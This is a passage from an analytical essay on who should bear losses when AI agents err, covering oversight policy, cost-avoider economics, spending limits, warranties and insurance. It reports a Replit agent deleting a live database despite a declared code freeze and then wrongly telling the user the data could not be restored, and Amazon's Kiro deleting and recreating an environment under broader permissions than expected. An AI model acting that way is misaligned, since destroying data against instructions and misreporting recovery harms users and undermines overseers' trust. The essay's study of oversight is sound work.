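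Sometimes the manufacturer gets the blame instead. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form when an accident is publicized immediately and someone nearby appears able to have stopped it.

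She writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but one can affect the other. A householder who blames themselves for the plumber being paid twice may never ask the provider for the money.

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, found a related problem in 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms (Green, 2022). He concluded that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies also make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use, which helps vendors and government agencies avoid accountability for the harm. Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. A democratic body would have to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

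An approval button could similarly persuade a buyer to accept an agent they would otherwise reject. Approval can still be useful, since participants in Yan's experiment blocked most of the unwanted actions. But a provider that relies on approval to make its agent safe should know how many errors its users catch.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds apps from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with it. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

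Lemkin could tell the agent to stop making changes, but he had no setting to enforce this. He also didn't realise that the version he was testing and the live app used the same database. After the deletion, the agent told him he could not restore the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he recovered it anyway and would now challenge such a claim instead of believing it.

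The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* is less sympathetic to Lemkin. It points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback function that also reversed database changes. Replit (2025) had announced more tools for viewing earlier versions of an app two months earlier. The Stack also questions whether such a new project deserved to be called "production", the term for a live system, and notes that Lemkin did not publish all his prompts, so outsiders can't check exactly what he told the agent. These are fair criticisms of how he handled the recovery and described the loss, but they don't show that he could have prevented the deletion.

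Replit blamed its own product. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, promised Lemkin a refund. Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and live use. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that users would not have to do anything to get this protection. According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, so its changes there don't directly alter live data.

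Other customers had worried about the same risk. In an undated thread on Replit's forum, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a beginner asked how to protect live data and learned that Replit did not directly allow separate databases. In another thread, *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a member described this as one of the most common questions from non-technical users. Replit could therefore see better than any one customer how many people the design put at risk.

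Elish's idea only partly fits this case. Some commentators blamed Lemkin, but the company did not. He had a large audience and posted about the deletion as it happened, so the company might have responded differently to a less prominent customer.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

Amazon responded very differently to the Kiro outage of December 2025. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* summarises the dispute. Four people familiar with the outage told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

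Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual changes. It added that the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

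The engineer could perhaps have checked those permissions, or insisted on seeing Kiro's plan before it ran. But the public accounts don't establish whether the engineer saw the plan or who set the permissions. If a colleague set them, the engineer may not have known how much Kiro could do. "User error" suggests a mistake by the person at the keyboard, but an organisation normally decides what its employees can access. Amazon's remedy was also organisational: it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

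Wang and colleagues say Kiro bypassed an existing two-person rule, but Amazon lists peer review among the safeguards it added afterwards. The accounts may describe different checks, one on changes and the other on access, but it is still unclear how much protection Amazon had at the time.

Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about the second outage. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected its cloud division "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon has a reason to defend Kiro because it sells the product to customers.

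Amazon published another rebuttal on 11 March 2026, this time about problems with its shopping site. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* mocks the rebuttal as part of a series. In one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error and said the cause was unrelated to AI, though it admitted that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The engineer could have checked the advice against another source, but Amazon was responsible for keeping its wiki up to date.

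Amazon is probably right that a person with the same access could have caused the December outage. That is a reason to blame the access controls rather than the model, but not necessarily a reason to blame the engineer. Amazon did not name anyone, so the engineer suffered far less than Uber's safety driver. The case is closer to Green's warning, because Amazon cited Kiro's default approval requests as evidence that the AI was not at fault, even though those requests had not prevented the outage.

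### What users, deployers and providers control

Users choose the agent's task, access and limits, and they know what they want. Herbosch argues that if people who choose to rely on an agent bear the resulting losses, they have a reason to rely on it only where the benefit is worth the risk.

Herbosch's argument depends on the developer giving users clear and accurate information so they can decide how far to rely on the agent. Lemkin did not know about the shared database, and the agent misinformed him about recovery. The argument also covers only people who had a choice, which excludes a patient whose doctor uses an AI without telling them and the babysitter who received an agent's false message.

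Deployers control employees' training, time and access. Koch and Wellbrock point out that a firm can buy a model, but not the practical knowledge of how its own invoices and customer exceptions work. They want each agent to have its own identity, with only the access it needs and credentials that the firm can revoke. Under that rule, Kiro would not have inherited an engineer's permissions. Many firms are far from this standard. In a survey they cite, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish their agents' actions from people's.

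Providers control the design and can see failures across many customers. Replit could protect every customer's live database with one change, while customers protecting their own would each have had to discover the danger first. Passi and Singh conclude that users should not be responsible for supervising systems that nobody designed to be supervised. They want providers and deployers to share the work of making oversight possible.

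However, a provider knows less than the user about what the user wanted. If it had to answer for every mistake, it might charge much more or stop its agents from making payments. Dividing the duty by type of error therefore makes more sense than giving all of it to one party.

### The cheapest preventer

Economists and lawyers have a principle for dividing losses. Htin takes it from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who called the relevant party the "cheapest cost avoider". A loss should fall on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to do so. American judges use a related test for negligence, the Learned Hand formula. A person is careless if they skip a precaution when

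*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose that once every two years, the household agent pays a $240 invoice twice, an expected loss of $10 a month. Comparing 20 payments a month with earlier ones, at 90 seconds each, would take the householder half an hour. If their time is worth $20 an hour, checking would cost $10 a month, which is the most it could save.

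Suppose the provider spends $240,000 a year on software that flags matching payments for 100,000 households, or 20 cents per household each month. If the householder spends a minute answering one flag a month, their time adds 33 cents. For that total of 53 cents, a system that caught 90% of duplicates would prevent $9 of expected losses. The provider can detect possible duplicates more cheaply than the householder can, but the householder still has to confirm whether two payments to the plumber were for two separate visits.

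By contrast, the family can prevent a wrong hotel booking at the lowest cost, as long as the agent shows them the date. Reading the date before approving the booking takes them about ten seconds, worth roughly six cents. If the agent picks the wrong month once in 100 bookings, the expected loss on a $1,500 room is $15.

| Error | Cheapest way to prevent it | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
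| The agent pays the plumber twice | Provider flags the matching payment, and the householder answers | Provider if it sent no flag, householder if they wrongly confirmed the payment |
| The agent books July instead of June | Family reads the date before approving | Family if the agent showed the date clearly, otherwise provider |
| Asked only for a sofa's price, the agent buys it | Provider blocks purchases that nobody requested | Provider |

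To prevent the sofa purchase, the householder would have to review every payment in advance to catch the rare one they never asked for. The provider can build one rule that prevents such payments for every user.

The principle does not always give a fair answer. The babysitter could prevent the loss of a day's work by phoning the family, which might take less effort than any check by the user or provider. But the babysitter never chose to deal with an agent and gets no benefit from it. If everyone who received a message from an agent had to phone its user, the total effort would also be much greater than one call suggests.

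The figures are also hard to obtain. Only the provider is likely to know how often its agents pay invoices twice. Htin adds that courts struggle to define the burden of overseeing an AI, and may assume after an accident that someone must have been careless. The answer can change as better automatic review makes it cheaper for the provider to catch more errors.

### Undo, spending limits and readable records

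An undo function helps whoever notices the error, even if nobody could have prevented it. Lemkin got his data back because Replit had one. But Replit's rollback also discarded everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits. A firm that discovered on Friday that its agent had damaged a file on Monday could lose the good work done in between by rolling back.

A spending limit caps the loss without requiring anyone to notice the error. With a limit of $300 per payment, the agent would have to ask before booking the $1,500 hotel, but it could still pay the plumber's second $240 invoice. A limit of $200 would make it ask about both, but would also interrupt more legitimate payments. Providers could set a cautious limit by default, perhaps no higher than the sum they would refund, and let users raise it, so that users would take a larger risk only if they chose to.

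Another remedy is to give users readable records of what the agent did. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an agent's result to see the steps and reasoning that produced it. If the agent recommended an internet contract, clicking on the price might show that it had looked at only one comparison site.

They also warn against showing everything to everyone. An expert doing risky work may need a detailed log, while a beginner may do better with automatic alerts and a short summary. The provider has to choose what to leave out, and may omit something the user needs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. Providers should therefore test whether a new display helps users find errors, not just whether they like it.

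Passi and Singh want providers to tell users what each control does and when to use it. A warning that test changes could affect live data would have helped Lemkin more than another settings menu.

One recommendation for deployers is a contractual right to see the logs after an incident and to commission an independent assessment. Without that right, a firm depends on the provider's goodwill when it most needs the evidence. The firm should also define in advance what counts as an incident, including cases where an agent reached a plausible result by an unacceptable method. Households cannot negotiate for these rights as a large company can, so they would need them from the law or from the provider's standard terms.

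### Protected time for reviewers

A deployer that wants its employees to catch errors has to give them time. Passi and Singh recommend that firms treat oversight as part of the job and provide training and staff for it, rather than add it to a full workload. Firms should also specify who can stop an agent, revoke its access, order it to repeat work or challenge its result.

Assigning the duty to a reviewer can be expensive. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month for a firm and a reviewer needs 90 seconds to check each one. That takes 25 hours a month, or $1,000 at $40 an hour. If the agent saves 60 hours of other work, the firm still gains 35, but if it saves only 20, the firm loses five. A firm that assigns the reviews without setting aside time for them makes the agent look profitable even in the second case, while giving the reviewer an impossible job.

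Time alone may not be enough. Htin would make it negligent for a deployer to put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the work around what people can do. For example, a judge might have to record their reasons before seeing a computer's risk score, so that the score doesn't shape their first opinion. Staff should also practise responding when the AI fails. These measures slow the work down, partly by design, which reduces the savings that led the firm to buy the system.

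Passi and Singh add that individual users should not be the only check. A team can review important work together, and the organisation can audit its agents over time. In Amazon's case, a second engineer might have questioned Kiro's access even if the first had not noticed it.

### Warranties and insurance

A warranty is a promise to put things right, usually by paying, if a product fails in a specified way. It gives the provider a financial reason to prevent the failure and spares the customer from proving negligence. Replit's refund to Lemkin was not a warranty, because it came after a public complaint and did not oblige the company to pay the next customer.

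Some providers already cover particular losses, as OpenAI does for certain copyright claims. A household agent's provider could start by covering losses from errors it can detect itself. If its software caught 90% of duplicate payments in the earlier example, reimbursing the rest would cost about $1 per household each month, plus the cost of handling claims.

The provider would need to attach conditions to its warranty. It might cover duplicate payments of up to $500, provided that the householder answered its alerts and reported the duplicate within 60 days. Without such conditions, some users would become careless and others might claim for payments they had meant to make. But too many conditions would return the duty to the user, and a warranty that applied only if the householder had independently confirmed every payment would be nearly worthless.

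A provider or deployer can also buy insurance against losses it could not afford, as Doctronic did for its prescription renewals in Utah. Htin expects insurers to act partly as regulators. If an insurer charges more for an agent without a spending limit, the provider will add one whenever that costs less than the extra premium. An insurer receives claims from many companies, so it may spot a pattern that a single company would miss or prefer to hide.

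But insurers need to know how often agents fail to set a sensible price, and many agents can fail at once. House fires usually happen separately, but one faulty update could make 100,000 agents each pay a $240 invoice twice on the same day, costing $24 million. An insurer has good reason to limit or exclude such losses, which could leave the provider uninsured against its worst failure. Insurance also pays only after the harm, so somebody still has to notice the error.

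### A duty that moves with control

The law could make users responsible only for errors they had a realistic chance to catch. Interface's proposal to move liability towards developers as users lose control is consistent with this approach, as is the British immunity for a person in a self-driving car. A user might have a duty to catch an agent's error only if the product showed them the relevant facts, gave them time to respond and had a working control. Otherwise the duty would pass to the provider, or to the deployer if its own staffing or settings had caused the problem.

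To enforce the developer's part, Htin proposes that courts presume the developer was negligent when an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut this by showing it followed a recognised standard for managing risk, such as the framework published by NIST, the American standards agency. Htin prefers this to strict liability, which he thinks would discourage innovation and open-source development by making developers pay even for unforeseeable harm.

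The presumption would help victims who cannot examine how the system works. But a developer could follow a standard and document every step without finding out whether users notice its agent's errors. Courts would then accept paperwork in place of effective oversight, which is close to the problem Green describes.

Green's demand for evidence suggests a stricter test: a provider that wanted to rely on its users' approval would have to plant errors in realistic tasks and measure how many the users caught. Anthropic's paid testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through, so approval alone would be a poor reason to make users responsible for such commands. Yan's participants did much better with requests in plain language, so a provider might be able to rely on users' approval for some kinds of purchase.

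Lawmakers would have to choose the pass mark, and there is no obvious figure. Testing would also take up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of OpenAI's. Providers might design their approval screens to do well in a short test, even if users stopped reading them after a month. The tests would therefore have to include long sessions and experienced users.

Users could also abuse the rule by switching off their controls to avoid responsibility. A householder who turns off approvals after a clear warning should still be responsible for a purchase that an approval card would have shown them, but not for an electricity bill that the agent missed, because no card would have mentioned it.
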